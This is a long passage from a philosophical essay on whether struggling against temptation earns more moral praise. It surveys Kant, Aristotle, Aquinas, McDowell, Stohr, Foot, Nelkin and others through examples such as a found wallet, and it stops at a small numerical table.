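The passage also fits badly with Kant's theory of freedom, as *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* explains in detail. Kant held that natural causes determine everything people experience, including human behaviour, and that freedom is possible only because there is another order of things outside space and time. In his example of a man who tells a malicious lie, investigators may trace the lie to the man's temperament, circumstances and earlier life, but they still blame him as if none of these had mattered. At the moment he lies, Kant writes, "it is entirely his fault". But if a free action is independent of every natural cause, it is hard to see how a strong desire could make it more difficult. Nobody could observe the difficulty either, since freedom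 never appears in experience. Yet people do judge some wrongdoers more responsible than others. If two people steal a chicken and someone had drugged one of them beforehand, the other is more responsible.

Claudia Blöser has tried to defend Kant by separating accountability from praise and blame. On her reading, a person is either accountable or not, but accountable people must exercise their freedom under empirical influences, and the strength of these influences can affect how much praise or blame they deserve. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* rejects this, arguing that obstacles might affect whether people exercise their freedom at all, but that anyone who does exercise it acts independently of circumstances, so the size of the obstacle should not change what they deserve.

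This objection damages Kant's system more than it damages the judgment about the stranger. A philosopher who rejects freedom outside time can still think that a rescue deserves more praise when it demands more of the rescuer. But she will have to explain why, and Kant doesn't help her much. The explanation may be the rescue's difficulty (the view recent philosophers call the Difficulty Thesis), the size of the sacrifice, or what both reveal about the rescuer.

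### The sorrowing philanthropist

Readers more often find the credit claim in an example from the *Groundwork*. Kant describes people so sympathetic that they take pleasure in spreading joy, without vanity or self-interest. He says their help conforms to duty and deserves praise and encouragement, but he denies that it has "true moral worth". He compares their sympathy to the love of honour, which also does good when it happens to coincide with the common interest.

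Kant then imagines that grief has clouded the mind of one of these philanthropists. The man still has the means to help, but he is so busy with his own troubles that other people's distress no longer touches him. He tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps anyway, solely because it is his duty. Kant says his action has moral worth only then. Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament, who bears his own sufferings patiently and expects others to do the same. Kant thinks this man too can find in himself a source of far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could provide.

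The poet Friedrich Schiller, who admired Kant but disliked his severity, made fun of this in the *Xenien*, a collection of satirical couplets he wrote with Goethe. In the English version that Simmons quotes, a man complains that he serves his friends gladly and so doubts his virtue. He is advised to try to despise them and then do "with aversion" what duty requires.

The joke works because Kant does deny moral worth to help that comes only from affection. But he never recommends aversion, and the grieving man feels none. The people he helps don't annoy him, and he isn't hoping to spend the money on himself. He has lost a desire that used to support the right action, but he hasn't gained a desire to do wrong. Helping takes him some effort, perhaps a great deal, but the tempted finder also has to overcome a competing desire. The grieving man's motive gives his action its worth, and Kant doesn't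 say the action would have been worthier if the man had loathed the people he helped.

Kant replied to Schiller's essay on grace and dignity in a footnote to his book on religion. He wrote that "a heart which is happy in the performance of its duty" is a mark of genuine virtue. He thought people who never feel this joy can't be certain they have come to love the good.

Simmons answers Schiller's joke by distinguishing the worth of an action from the worth of a person. An action has moral worth if the agent does it from duty, while a person has moral worth if she has adopted the moral law as her principle and stands ready to act on it, even when she acts from some other motive. A mother who feeds her child out of love may be completely committed to doing right, and her love does not reduce her moral worth. If the man in Schiller's joke is like her, he has no reason to worry. If he helps his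 friends only while he enjoys it, Kant does have a complaint about him, but despising his friends would not correct the fault.

Kant would likewise object that the unreflective finder's honesty depends on his mood, not that he is cheerful. The finder may stop being honest when his mood changes, just as a man who helps his friends only for pleasure may drop them when they become tiresome.

### Battle citations and fitness reports

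In *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Henson tried to explain what the grieving man shows by distinguishing two models of moral worth in Kant's writings. He compared the model in the *Groundwork* to a battle citation, which an army awards for a victory against heavy odds. On this model, an action has moral worth only if respect for duty was the sole motive in its favour. He compared the other, which he drew from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, to a fitness report, which certifies that a soldier is ready for whatever comes. An action can have this kind of worth even if the agent also wanted to do it, as long as respect for duty was present and would have been enough on its own.

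Henson's comparison makes Kant's remarks seem somewhat less harsh. An army can honour a soldier for bravery in a desperate battle without wishing for more desperate battles. Similarly, Kant could give special credit to the grieving man and still think it better, all things considered, for people to help one another with pleasure. On the fitness report, the decent finder does as well as anyone if he would have been honest without his good mood. The flawless finder would always be fit for duty, if "duty" were the right word, but it could never win a citation because it never has to struggle.

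Barbara Herman thought that neither model captured the argument of the *Groundwork*. In *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981), she objected that a helpful inclination leads to right action only by luck. In her best-known example, a sympathetic man sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of the Museum of Fine Arts and helps because he always wants to help, but the person is an art thief. Herman argued that a moral motive must give the agent an interest in whether the action is right, so that it is no accident when he does the right thing.

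The motive of duty usually acts as what Herman calls a *limiting condition*. A shopper who wants to be economical doesn't buy things merely because they are cheap, but her concern for economy stops her from buying an expensive car. Similarly, a person with the motive of duty does what she wants only if it is morally acceptable. Unlike economy, duty can also move her to act when she has no other motive. On Herman's view, an action has moral worth when duty is its primary motive, even if affection is also present.

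She therefore reads Kant's philanthropist as one man at two different times. While he enjoyed helping people, he acted from sympathy and did not consider whether helping was right. When his sympathy disappears and he still helps, he must be acting from duty. The loss of sympathy reveals his motive but adds nothing to its worth. It does not follow that someone with plenty of sympathy could never act from duty, or that he would deserve less credit if he did.

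Kant's text gives Herman some support. Kant introduces his examples by saying that it is much harder to tell whether people act from duty when they also have an immediate inclination to do the same thing. He also says that hindrances let a good will "shine forth all the more brightly", as if the light were there already. But he insists repeatedly that worthy actions come solely from duty, and a reader who takes this literally will end up closer to the battle citation view. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* reports that Noa Latham takes it literally and objects that we can't make sense of an agent who has several motives for an action but acts on only one of them.

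Simmons thinks Henson and Herman both treat duty as a pull that must be strong enough to overcome other pulls, whereas Kant thought of it as a principle that the agent either adopts or does not. A shopkeeper's sense of duty might be strong enough to keep her honest without any profit motive, yet still give way if dishonesty became profitable. Her real principle would then be to deal honestly unless it costs too much, which isn't a moral principle, however often it leads her to act well.

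A lecturer at Pomona College raises a simpler doubt in course notes on Herman's paper. Herman may have shown that duty can coexist with other motives, but the lecturer thinks she has not shown that Kant doesn't prefer the grudging helper to the affectionate one. That seems fair, since Kant does rank the cold man who helps from duty above the warm man who helps from warmth. But he is comparing a principled person with an unprincipled one, so we can infer little from it about two principled people who differ only in how much they enjoy helping. For such a pair, Herman's reading makes better sense of Kant than the battle citation does, particularly given Kant's praise for the happy heart.

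### Whether the law guides a holy will or only describes it

If a holy will has no duties, perhaps the moral law describes what it does without being a norm for it, as geology describes granite. Tolley (2006) defends a view of this sort in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*. He argues that a law is a *norm* for something only if three conditions hold: the thing can both follow the law and fail to follow it, it remains the same kind of thing when it fails, and the law stays valid even if nobody follows it.

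Traffic laws are norms for drivers because a driver who breaks them is still a driver, and the speed limit would remain in force even if everyone broke it. The laws of geology are not norms for stones, because no stone can break them. The moral law is a norm for human beings in the same way that traffic laws are for drivers, but a holy will cannot break it. Tolley concludes that the moral law expresses the essential nature of such a will and is not a norm for it.

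In *Kant’s derivation of the moral ‘ought’ from a metaphysical ‘is’*, Marshall (2017) suggests that even the human "ought" may be a kind of description. On his reading, "the tempted finder ought to return the wallet" means that her reason can determine what she wills and that she would return it if nothing else influenced her. Kant does write that the "ought" is strictly speaking a "will" that holds for every rational being whose reason meets no hindrance. Marshall presents this as a defensible interpretation and does not claim to have refuted the others. If he is right, the absence of an "ought" hardly counts against the flawless finder, because the word only indicates that other finders have competing motives.

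Allen Wood took the opposite view to Tolley's in *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), holding that the laws of every will must be normative but that for a holy will they are not obligatory. Tolley found this hard to understand and thought it contradicted Kant. Bojanowski reaches a similar conclusion to Wood's in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, which is mainly about whether machines could resemble Kant's perfect beings. He rejects the common view that the moral law merely describes such beings, and thinks they recognise it as normative without experiencing it as obligatory.

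On Bojanowski's account, people who act against the moral law remain conscious of it in two ways. They understand that their way of acting could not be a principle for everyone, and they feel a humiliating pain. In human beings this understanding and pain usually occur together, but they are distinct. It seems possible for a being to fully understand why nobody should keep the wallet without ever feeling the law as a check on its wishes.

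Bojanowski and Wood have the better case if a norm is a standard that an agent uses in deciding what to do, unlike a law of nature, which a stone follows without deciding anything. According to Kant, a perfectly good will acts through its idea of the good, so the flawless finder returns the wallet because it sees that keeping it would be wrong. The finder can consider keeping the wallet and reject the idea, as a chess player can consider and reject a losing move. Keeping the wallet would violate the standard even though the finder never does it. Tolley can reply that he defined norms by the agent's own ability to fail, and on that definition he is right. But he also thinks that a holy will governs itself by principles from its own essence and is a perfect example of practical reason, so he doesn't place it outside morality either.

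Kant also thinks that a being that cannot go wrong can still be free. He told his students that the freedom of a divine will is "easier to comprehend than that of the human will", a remark that *The Development of Kant's Conception of Divine Freedom* (2021) tries to explain. In *Kant on Will and Freedom*, Kozyra cites a private note in which Kant denies that the ability to act against the moral law proves freedom.

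In the Kingdom of Ends, Kant's imagined community of all rational beings, the sovereign makes the same laws as the members but has no duties under them. The sovereign also has no needs and unlimited power, so the flawless finder, which can still make mistakes such as ringing the wrong doorbell, could not be sovereign. Still, Kant was evidently willing to put a being without duties at the head of the moral community. The flawless finder earns no merit on his scale, because it has no obstacles to overcome. But he would not rank it below the tempted finder for that reason, since he tells her to work towards a will like its own.

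## Virtue and self-control

Long before Kant described an ideal will with nothing to overcome, Aristotle took a similar view, ranking people who do right gladly above people who have to fight themselves to do it. Many philosophers of virtue today agree with him, but they disagree about what the better person may still feel. She might regret what she has to give up to do right, or be briefly tempted not to do it, and it is not obvious whether such feelings are flaws or part of what makes her good.

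### Aristotle's ranking

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle ranks four conditions of character, which four guests at a party can illustrate. All of them have drunk as much wine as is good for them. The first has full virtue and doesn't want another glass. The second wants one badly but refuses it, which takes self-control. The third also knows he should stop, but drinks another glass anyway out of weakness of will. The fourth sees no reason to stop and drinks happily, which is vice.

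Schroeder (2016) points out in *The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics* that the fourth guest's desires and actions agree. Only his reasons are wrong. The best and worst guests are therefore both at peace with themselves, so Aristotle can't be ranking people by inner peace alone. He admires the first guest because her desires agree with a correct judgment.

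Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who took much of his ethics from Aristotle, argues in the *Summa Theologiae* (New Advent, *Question 155. Continence*) that the self-controlled man and the weak man have the same strong desires and the same correct judgment, and differ only in what they choose. The man with *temperance*, the virtue that concerns bodily pleasures, has gone further than a self-controlled man like the second guest, because his appetites obey his reason too. Aristotle calls self-control good and praiseworthy, so the second guest deserves some credit for refusing the glass he craves. But he would be better off without the craving, and it would be silly to cultivate it just to have something to refuse.

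Full virtue takes practice. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, as Geoffrey Scarre (2013) explains in *The continence of virtue*. Aristotle distinguished full virtue from *natural virtue*, an inborn tendency to behave well without the guidance of good judgment. A naturally bold person, for example, may rush into pointless danger. An unreflective man who returns wallets because he is good-natured has natural virtue at most.

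Aristotle contrasted virtue with self-control only for bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex. Schroeder shows how recent philosophers have extended the contrast to courage, honesty, charity and almost everything else. The extension causes trouble because a soldier who stands his ground may give up his life, while a guest who refuses a fifth drink gives up very little. Aristotle himself saw that courage was different. In a passage quoted in Schuster's *Complex Harmony* (2020), he says that a brave man finds the prospect of death painful, and more so the happier and more virtuous he is, because he has more to lose. Aristotle thinks this makes him no less brave, and probably braver.

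### Why gods are not temperate

At the start of Book VII, Aristotle adds a condition at each end of his scale. One is a heroic or godlike excellence, which Homer's Priam claimed for his son Hector, and the other is brutishness. Aristotle says that neither a god nor a beast has virtue or vice. A god's condition is higher than virtue, and a beast's is of a different kind from vice.

In Book X, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks which virtuous acts we could attribute to the gods. He thinks it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. They have no dangers to face bravely and nobody to give money to. Praising them for temperance would be in poor taste, since they have no bad appetites.

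A human being with no bad appetites can still be temperate. Aristotle's gods can't be, because they lack the ordinary appetites as well as the bad ones. They don't get hungry, so there is no right or wrong amount of food for them to want. A temperate woman gets hungry, enjoys her food, and loses interest when she has had enough. Aristotle thought that someone who took no pleasure in food would be defective, and hardly human. Temperance is a good condition of appetites that could have turned out badly, so it requires having appetites but not having bad ones.

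Under this distinction, the flawless finder could be either of two beings. The first has no use for money, and praising it for returning $200 would be as odd as praising Zeus for returning a deposit. The second could use $200 and would be pleased to earn it, but would never want it at the owner's expense. It resembles the temperate woman, except that her appetites might still go wrong someday. Aristotle's remarks about the gods imply that the first being is not virtuous, but they don't settle whether the second is. If the first being is like a god, Aristotle's ranking places it above virtue rather than below it.

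### McDowell on silenced reasons

The philosopher John McDowell tried to explain how a virtuous person does right without a struggle. On his account, when a virtuous soldier under fire sees that courage requires him to stay, the danger stops being a reason to run. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* (Haug 2022) quotes him as saying that such considerations are "silenced altogether—not overridden". Most people picture the soldier weighing the danger against his duty and staying because duty weighs more, but McDowell thought that this described self-control.

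McDowell asks why, if the virtuous soldier weighs the danger as a reason for running away, we shouldn't picture him as also feeling some inclination to run. If he does feel it, he differs from the self-controlled soldier only in how strong the inclination is or how easily he resists it. Anyone who believes the two differ in kind must therefore deny that the virtuous soldier weighs the danger at all.

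Haug separates three claims here. The virtuous person has no desire to act against virtue, has no reason to do so, and sees no value in doing so. The claims apply only where virtue clearly requires one course of action. On these claims, the decent finder of the wallet knows what $200 can buy, but its usefulness gives him no reason to keep this $200. The tempted finder thinks it gives her a reason, though a weaker one than the owner's claim to the money. McDowell also holds that nothing a person gives up for virtue is a genuine loss to her, so a truly courageous person can face death with a kind of serenity.

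He admits that he has described an ideal, and that the best people we usually meet combine virtue with some self-control. Several of his critics think it is the wrong ideal.

### Dismissing people to save the firm

Karen Stohr (2003), in *Moral Cacophony*, argues that a virtuous person will sometimes find it painful and difficult to do the right thing. In her main example, which Schroeder quotes at length, a woman owns a small company and has grown fond of her longtime employees. Demand falls, and after making every other saving she can, she must dismiss several of them or the firm will fail and everyone will lose their jobs. She rightly decides to dismiss them. On the morning of the dismissals she feels anxious, and she drives to work hoping that the people on her list have found other jobs. Afterwards she worries about their mortgages and their children.

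Another owner might make the same decision, sleep well and hand out the notices with ease. She looks more like McDowell's ideal, since nothing disturbs her once she has seen what she must do, but most people would think her callous. Stohr likewise thinks something is missing in parents who find it painless to punish their children, and in teachers who find it painless to give low grades to students who have tried hard.

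Defenders of McDowell have tried to show that his view allows for grief. Louise Vigani suggests that, for McDowell, virtue silences considerations only in practical reasoning, so a virtuous person can still mourn what she gives up. Haug replies that this is inconsistent. Either the employees' livelihoods have real value, so the owner has suffered a real loss and McDowell was wrong to deny it, or they don't, and she has nothing to mourn. Haug's reply seems decisive against the claim that virtue never involves loss, because the employees are no less worth worrying about when the owner is right to let them go.

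Stohr therefore needs another way to tell virtue from self-control. She proposes that a virtuous person's feelings match her correct judgments of value, whereas a self-controlled person's feelings don't. The owner judges that her employees' livelihoods matter a great deal and feels accordingly, so her distress is part of her virtue. Stohr also describes a woman who misses her favourite television programme to help a friend. The woman judges that the programme has no value in the circumstances but still hankers after it, so she is only self-controlled. Scarre finds this too severe. He says the woman can think it a pity that her friend needed her just then without having wanted to watch television instead.

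Schroeder also thinks Stohr's test is too strict, because it would turn every slight excess or shortage of pain into a case of self-control. He prefers to appeal to another of Aristotle's virtues, *endurance*, which concerns pain. The owner who dismisses people with ease has the corresponding vice, hardness, because she feels less pain than she should. On this view, she was never the virtuous person in the story. Schuster objects that an earlier version of this proposal is too harsh. A woman who does the right thing for the right reason, but minds a little too much or too little, would count as having a vice even though she still seems basically good.

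### Five people who do the right thing

Schuster argues that philosophers have confused two conflicts, and therefore two kinds of self-control. He describes five people who all do the right thing for the right reason.

- Veronica has to judge an art competition that her daughter has entered. The daughter has low self-esteem and her entry doesn't deserve a prize. Veronica judges fairly and isn't tempted to cheat, but it pains her.
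- Connie is in the same position and is tempted to cheat. She resists.
- Consuela, also in that position, shuts out all concern for her daughter while she judges, and feels nothing.
- Connor finds domestic life dull and keeps thinking about the thrill of an affair. He isn't moved to have one, but he minds missing it.
- Conrad goes with his best friend to her father's wake, as he promised. He never considers staying away, but he keeps thinking about the baseball game he is missing.

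Connie has a *motivational* conflict, because she feels moved to do two incompatible things. Veronica has only an *evaluative* conflict. She values two things she can't have together and is sad about the one she gives up, but the sadness doesn't move her to cheat. Schuster thinks that a motivational conflict always puts a person below full virtue, except perhaps in tragic cases. An evaluative conflict puts her below it only if she cares about the wrong thing, as Connor does in valuing infidelity, or about the right thing at the wrong time or to the wrong degree. Conrad's baseball game is innocent but has no place at a wake, and Consuela doesn't care enough. Veronica makes none of these mistakes, so her conflict is compatible with full virtue.

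To defend this account, Schuster has to show that someone can value a thing without being moved to pursue it. His example is a diner who values her health but orders dessert without feeling any pull towards the kale. He also has to answer Stohr, who thinks a virtuous person can be drawn to an action under one description ("protect my daughter") but have no desire for it under another ("cheat"). Schuster replies that a virtuous judge would see that these are the same action. Once Veronica thinks of it as cheating to spare her daughter's feelings, it no longer attracts her.

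Haug doubts that the two conflicts are so separate. He accepts that there is no logical connection between sadness about a loss and a desire to prevent it, but he cites decades of research showing that in human beings the sadness tends to produce the desire. In an example he takes from Marcia Baron, a man at the scene of an accident can help either his wife, who is in pain but in no danger, or a stranger who will die without immediate aid. He must help the stranger. If he is a good husband, his wife's pain distresses him, and this distress will very probably make him want to go to her, as it ordinarily should. He can't suspend that connection for a single occasion, and it would be absurd to ask him to train himself for an emergency he may never face again. Haug concludes that if the distress is compatible with virtue, the desire must be too.

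The husband is therefore tempted, but it is hard to think worse of him for it. Schuster comes close to admitting this in a footnote about a general who must send soldiers to certain death, though he suspects that a better agent would register the loss without being tempted to avoid it. He may be right, but such an agent would be better than any human being has reason to be. Connie differs from the husband because she treats cheating as something she might do. Her love for her daughter is as good as Veronica's, but loving a child doesn't require that. The husband has only felt the pull of his wife's pain, and he would resemble Connie if he started working out how he might explain the stranger's death.

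### A difference of degree

Haug concludes that without McDowell's silencing, virtue and self-control can differ only in degree, in how often or how strongly people want the wrong thing. Scarre reaches the same conclusion by considering how people improve. He imagines two neighbours, Jim and Jack, who are each in bed on a Sunday when they remember promising to drive their mothers to visit a friend in hospital. Both want to stay in bed, but they get up. Jim is content to resist such temptations one at a time, while Jack also wants to become someone who would get up without a struggle and treats this morning as practice.

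If Jack keeps practising self-control, the mornings should become easier. Scarre defines virtue as self-control that has matured with practice and become more stable, effective and self-aware. He sees no point at which Jack would stop being self-controlled and become virtuous instead. The work never ends, because bad habits, depression, new temptations or complacency can undo it. In his view, a person who no longer needed self-control would be "either a god or a zombie".

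Haug's second paper, *Continence, Temperance, and Motivational Conflict*, draws on psychological studies of self-control. The studies use questionnaires, with items such as "I am good at resisting temptations", and reports that people make on their phones during the day. People who score high report fewer conflicting desires than average and less effortful resistance, whereas the traditional picture implies that they should have many unruly desires and great skill in suppressing them. Some studies suggest that they are rather poor at resisting temptation directly. They do well because they avoid it, for example by buying the small tub of ice cream or walking home along a street without a bakery. Haug infers that temperance and self-control overlap, and may even be a single trait.

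The evidence is useful, but it can be interpreted another way. The people whom psychologists call self-controlled may be closer to what Aristotle called temperate, in which case the questionnaires are mislabeled. Haug considers a version of this reply from Neil Levy and answers that he is interested in the capacities people actually have, whatever the everyday word means. That interest is reasonable, but it doesn't remove Aristotle's distinction between self-control and temperance. The studies also concern goals that people value, such as losing weight, and someone could pursue those efficiently while treating other people badly.

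Scarre and Haug are persuasive about whole characters. Hardly anyone is always virtuous or always merely self-controlled, and Jack doesn't move from self-control to virtue on a particular date. Single occasions are easier to classify. Schuster suggests using the old categories for what a person does and feels at a particular moment, and on a given Sunday Jack either has to persuade himself to get out of bed or he doesn't. Virtue that needs upkeep is still different from self-control, just as a back kept healthy by daily exercise is still a healthy back.

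### Foot on where the difficulty comes from

Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who helped revive the study of virtue, noticed that people have conflicting intuitions about difficulty. They feel that doing right takes great virtue when it is very hard, but also that someone who finds it hard must be lacking in virtue. In *Virtues and Vices* (1978), she answers that which intuition is right depends on what makes doing right hard.

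Foot's example is a man who could steal and get away with it. If he is poor, his circumstances make honesty harder, and he shows more virtue by not stealing than a rich man would. If he finds it hard because he tends to covet other people's things, the difficulty shows that his honesty is incomplete. She treats charity in the same way. Having to make a great sacrifice, or to help a rival in need, severely tests a man's charity. But among people who face the same test, the one who helps easily shows the most charity, because sympathy for others is part of the virtue. She adds that grief is a circumstance too, so Kant's sorrowing philanthropist does need more virtue than usual.

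Scarre and Stohr both object to the comparison between the rich man and the poor man. The rich man might be just as honest, and would prove it if he lost his money in a crash. Stohr suggests that the poor man at least has the chance to let his virtue "shine forth". Scarre replies that this gives us better evidence of his honesty without making him any more honest. Scarre is right, and Foot's answer is safer as a claim about what we can learn from an action. We learn more about an agent from an honest act in hard circumstances than from the same act in easy ones.

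Foot also assumes that a poor man who isn't tempted to steal finds it easy to be honest. Schuster doubts this. A father who feeds his family on expired hot dogs may have no inclination to steal and still find it hard to walk past the shop, because he knows his children would eat better if he stole.

It is also unclear whether a fierce appetite or hot temper that a man was born with belongs to his circumstances or his character. Aquinas answered this when replying to the objection that the self-controlled man strives more and so should earn a greater reward. He held that resisting strong desires earns a man more merit if they are strong because of his bodily constitution or because pleasures are close at hand, but that weak desires earn him more if they are weak because his reason or his love of God is strong. An inborn temper therefore counts as something that happened to him, like poverty,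 at least until he has had a fair chance to do something about it. That last condition isn't in Aquinas's reply, but Foot's distinction needs something like it, because a man of fifty who has never tried to curb his temper can't go on blaming his constitution.

### A being with nothing to correct

Foot also proposed that human virtues are *correctives*, each of which counters a common human failing. Courage and temperance are virtues because fear and the desire for pleasure often lead people astray. Industriousness is a virtue because people are tempted to be idle, and humility because they tend to think too well of themselves. Justice and charity make up for a lack of motivation, since most people care less about the rights and welfare of others than they should. There is no virtue of looking after oneself in the ordinary way, because people hardly need encouragement to do it.

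Foot's account does not show that morality depends on weakness. It does imply that courage would not be a virtue for a being that never felt fear, and something similar would apply to honesty in the flawless finder, which has no greed to correct. But Foot is explaining why certain traits are valuable to human beings in general, and her explanation doesn't require each honest person to have a tendency to steal. A being that needs no correction may also already have what the correction is for, just as people with perfect eyesight see well without glasses.

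People need the virtues of justice and charity because they care too little about others. If the flawless finder already cares enough, it has what these virtues are meant to supply. It still returns the $200 because the owner needs it. We might decline to call the finder honest, as Aristotle declined to call the gods temperate, because the word was designed for human beings, but that wouldn't show a fault in the finder.

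An agent that is never tempted need not be like the owner who hands out the notices with ease, because it can still feel sorrow. If it ran the small company, it could dismiss the employees without any temptation to do otherwise and still grieve for them. Haug claims only that grief brings temptation in beings like us, so his evidence doesn't count against this. An untempted agent that felt nothing at the loss would be defective, but its defect would be coldness, which a frequently tempted person could also have.

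### Which conflicts count against a person

Suppose a woman who finds a wallet has a daughter who needs a winter coat. She returns the money and is sad on the way home because the coat will have to wait. Her sadness is part of good character, and she would be a worse mother without it. Now suppose that when she opened the wallet, she also felt a brief pull towards spending the money on the coat. McDowell and Schuster would both judge her somewhat less virtuous for that. This seems harsh if the pull came only from concern for her daughter and she never began to treat keeping the money as an option.

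If a woman finds a wallet and stands on the pavement working out whether anyone has seen her, she is already considering keeping it. She may still return it, and she deserves credit for her self-control, but a more honest woman would not have had to stop herself. She would also fall short if she had no wish to keep the money but disliked the owner and was sorry to see her get it back. She would have no temptation to resist, but her ill will would still be a fault. And if her daughter has been cold all week and it never occurs to her that the money could buy a coat, she feels no conflict only because she doesn't care as she should about her daughter's need.

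## Whether a harder struggle earns more praise

According to the credit claim, the harder a woman has to struggle to stop herself from keeping a wallet she found, the more praise she deserves. She might then deserve more praise than a man who finds a wallet and never thinks of keeping the money, although Aristotle would call him the better person. Philosophers usually discuss this claim as part of the *Difficulty Thesis*, which holds that the harder it is for someone to do the right thing, the more praise she deserves for succeeding and the less blame for failing.

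The Difficulty Thesis is broader than the credit claim. It covers blame as well as praise, and all kinds of difficulty rather than only the effort of resisting temptation. Both concern how hard an act is for the person who does it. Climbing four flights of stairs to the owner's flat is easy for a postman but very hard for someone on crutches.

### Effort, cost and long odds

Suppose the wallet's owner lives eleven miles away. Returning it could be hard because the finder is tired, wants the money, and has to force himself to go. It could also cost him a day's wages, which is a loss even if he gives them up without hesitation. Or rain might have smudged the address, so he will probably fail to find her however hard he tries.

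In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford explains all difficulty as effort. She argues that complexity, length and the need for skill make an activity difficult only because they make it require intense effort. Von Kriegstein, in *On Being Difficult* (2019), thinks this leaves out the difficulty that comes from a low chance of success. Carrying furniture down the stairs takes a great deal of effort, but anyone reasonably strong can count on managing it. When good violinists attempt a piece that only a virtuoso can play easily, they may not be trying any harder than the virtuoso does, but they are more likely to make a mistake.

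Von Kriegstein adds a case about responsibility. A dying boy named Peter asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. Both promise to do so, and both fail. The mother was unlikely to hit two home runs, but trying took no extra effort because she would have played just as hard anyway. Von Kriegstein thinks the difficulty may reduce her responsibility for the broken promise, while the father can't plausibly excuse himself by saying that chopping wood is hard work.

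Dana Nelkin is the best-known defender of the idea that difficulty affects praise and blame. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (2016), she understands difficulty as the need for great effort or great sacrifice, and she denies that probabilities can capture either. In her example, Drew has so much willpower that the odds are 99 to 1 that Drew will refuse another drink, but refusing still takes great effort. Similarly, a soldier may be almost certain to throw herself on a grenade to save others, but this makes her sacrifice no smaller. Von Kriegstein replies that these cases show only that low probability is a different kind of difficulty. He takes no position on whether this kind matters to moral responsibility.

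Low odds of success seem to matter least for praise. If two finders search equally hard for the owner at the smudged address and one happens to meet her on the stairs, he was lucky, and the other deserves as much credit. Low odds can still make an attempt more impressive, because persisting with a search that will probably fail takes commitment, but then we admire the commitment.

Struggling against temptation also differs from making a sacrifice. The flawless finder could walk eleven miles through sleet and lose a day's wages without ever being tempted to turn back. It would not struggle in the sense that matters to the credit claim, but it could still earn a lot of praise under a version of the Difficulty Thesis based on sacrifice.

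### Nelkin's search for an explanation

If difficulty does affect praise, one explanation is that it reveals how much someone cares. *Difficulty & quality of will* (Hartford, 2022) gives the example of promising to attend a friend's piano recital, which then falls on the night of a snowstorm. Someone who leaves home hours early to get there shows her friend how much the promise matters to her. Someone who stays home may still care enough, though not as much as she might.

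Nelkin notes that, on this explanation, difficulty matters only as evidence of how much a person cares. Someone who did an easy thing and a hard thing with the same high degree of concern would be equally praiseworthy for both, and an observer who could read minds would not need the hard act to see her concern. Nelkin also doubts that difficulty is a reliable sign of how deeply a person cares.

Another possible explanation comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible when what moves them to act is suitably responsive to reasons. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson tried to extend this theory to degrees of responsibility by measuring how responsive a person is. Nelkin argues that even a very fine measure of responsiveness would miss facts about difficulty. Drew's case suggests why. She refuses the drink 99 times out of 100, so she may respond to reasons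 as reliably as someone who doesn't much like alcohol, but she has to work far harder.

She concludes that all the prominent accounts of responsibility she considers need an added dimension to accommodate difficulty and sacrifice, including accounts on which we are responsible only if our actions are not determined in advance. Her defence of the thesis therefore relies heavily on judgments about cases, which her critics can try to explain differently.

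Hartford suggests that difficulty may sometimes create concern as well as reveal it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long and painful illness may come to love her in a way he never would have in an easier marriage. She leaves open whether this interpretation is right, but even if it is, it gives little support to the credit claim. The husband's love may deepen because of his wife's need and the years he spends looking after her, even if he never wanted to leave.

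### When difficulty earns nothing

In Hartford's second version of the recital, the night is warm and the journey easy, but the promiser finds it tiresome to make an effort for her friends. To attend, she would have to exhaust herself pretending to be supportive. This could take as much effort as getting through the snow, but it wouldn't excuse her for staying at home, because her difficulty comes from not caring enough about her friend. Someone who can't wait to hear the recital seems to deserve more praise than she does, partly because going is so easy for him.

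Philippa Foot distinguished difficulty caused by a person's circumstances from difficulty caused by her faults. Bradford makes a similar point about blame in *Hard to Know* (2017), arguing that difficulty alone does not reduce blame and that its source matters. She thinks difficulty can still matter, however, because people have a limited capacity for effort, and using it in one place leaves less for another. A nurse who snaps at a colleague after sixteen hours on a ward has a better excuse than one who snaps because she has never bothered to be patient, even if both found it equally hard to keep quiet.

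How much someone stands to lose doesn't settle how much they are to blame either. Hartford discusses the film *Force Majeure*, in which a father, Tomas, runs from an approaching avalanche and leaves his wife and children on a restaurant terrace. His wife has grounds to resent him, even though staying might have killed him. She would have no such grounds to resent a waiter who ran from the same danger, because Tomas owed the family more than the waiter did.

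Some obstacles even reduce praise for doing right. If a wife could have an affair only by renting a car and driving halfway across the country, despite her fear of driving, she earns less credit for staying faithful. Even if she strongly wanted to resist, her fear and the distance also helped deter her.

Julia Markovits, in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), doubts that ease or difficulty can measure the depth of a person's concern. On her view, an action has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it match, in content and strength, the reasons why she ought to do it. This match could be as close in a trivial kindness as in a desperate rescue. Her doubt is also reasonable because ease and difficulty can have causes other than how much a person cares. A man who finds it hard to get up on Sunday and drive his mother to the hospital may not care much about her, or he may adore her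 and be depressed. His cheerful brother may do it easily because he loves her more or because he was awake anyway.

One can also reject the Difficulty Thesis altogether. On this view, difficulty is at best a rough guide to how much praise someone deserves, and people overrate it because it matters when deciding when to praise, which is a separate question. A teacher may congratulate a hot-tempered pupil for getting through a lesson without shouting and say nothing to the girl beside him, who never shouts. The praise will help him do it again tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that he deserves more credit than she does.

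The hope of encouraging people explains much everyday praise, but not all of it. We admire people long dead for what they had to overcome, and we can't be hoping to encourage them. In those cases, the critic has to argue that difficulty is a sign of something else, most obviously concern.

### An example with numbers

Nobody can measure concern or temptation in units, but invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose someone who finds a wallet returns it whenever her concern to do right plus her effort is greater than her temptation to keep it.

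| Finder | Concern | Effort | Temptation | Concern plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

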